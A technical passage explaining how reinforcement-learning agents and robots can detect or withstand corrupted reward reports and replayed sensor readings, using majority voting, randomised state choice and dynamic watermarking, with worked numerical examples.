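An agent can overcome false reward reports if it can also learn about a state's reward from other states, for instance because a person sometimes evaluates a situation the agent isn't in. Suppose the reports from at most q states are false. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get a report from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states in total. In the second case, the agent can accept the reward that most reports agree on. If reports from up to three states might be false, reports from seven states are enough, because at least four will be true and therefore agree.

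An attacker can win such a vote only by corrupting more states than the defender has allowed for and making their reports agree. Corrupting three of the seven achieves nothing, however large the changes. A flaw shared by all seven would defeat the vote, so the defender gains little from reports that pass through the same vulnerable sensor.

When the agent can't get independent reports, Everitt and colleagues also suggest that it choose at random among many states that look good, rather than pick the one with the highest apparent reward. Suppose 100 states appear to earn at least 0.9, the agent can stay in any of them, and at most five have false rewards. It then earns at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 per step on average. The attacker would have to corrupt a large share of the good states to do much harm.

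### Testing a sensor with a secret action

A defender can sometimes tell whether a channel is clean by adding a secret random signal to its commands, as with the watermarked robot arm. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) shows that an attacker who controls a sensor but doesn't know the signal can distort the readings only slightly without being detected.

*A Dynamic Watermarking Algorithm for Finite Markov Decision Problems* (2021) extends this to tasks with a finite number of states and actions. The two rooms show how it might work. An agent in room 1 normally presses b and stays there, so an attacker can keep replaying an old observation of room 1. If the agent instead presses a at random one time in a hundred, it should see room 0 after each of those presses. A replay that still shows room 1 reveals the attack, after an average of 100 steps. These tests lower the agent's value in room 1 from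 9.5 to 9.36 (1.4%). Testing ten times as often would reveal the attack sooner but reduce the agent's value further.

With noisy sensors, the strength of the secret signal matters. Parameshwaran and colleagues, who ran the robot-arm tests, calculate how a replay changes the errors in the predicted images. To a first approximation, the average error stays the same, but the old signal and the missing current one both add to its variance. If the normal variance of one image feature is 1 and the signal adds v, a replay raises the variance of the error to 1 + 2v. The evidence per reading is then

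D = [2v − ln(1 + 2v)] / (2 ln 2) bits.

For v = 0.1, each reading provides about 0.013 bits, so the detector needs about 780 readings to collect 10 bits. Doubling v cuts the number to about 220 readings. Weaker signals disturb the machine less but take disproportionately longer to reveal an attack. Real detectors can work faster by combining many features. *DynaMark* (2025), a system for industrial machine tools, adjusts the signal's strength as it runs, based on the machine's state and the detector's performance. Parameshwaran and colleagues do the same for their robot arm.

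A watermark only lets the defender detect that a channel is false. To act safely, the defender needs another source of information. Parameshwaran and colleagues' robot brakes after an alarm using sensors in its arm, which the researchers assume the attacker can't corrupt.

An attacker that sees the actual commands can still pass the test, as in the perfect illusory attack, but it must simulate the commands' effects before each observation is due. *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches a related conclusion for agents that learn values without a model of the environment. Its algorithm can guarantee detection without false alarms only if the defender has an "informational advantage". A secret signal can give the defender such an advantage.
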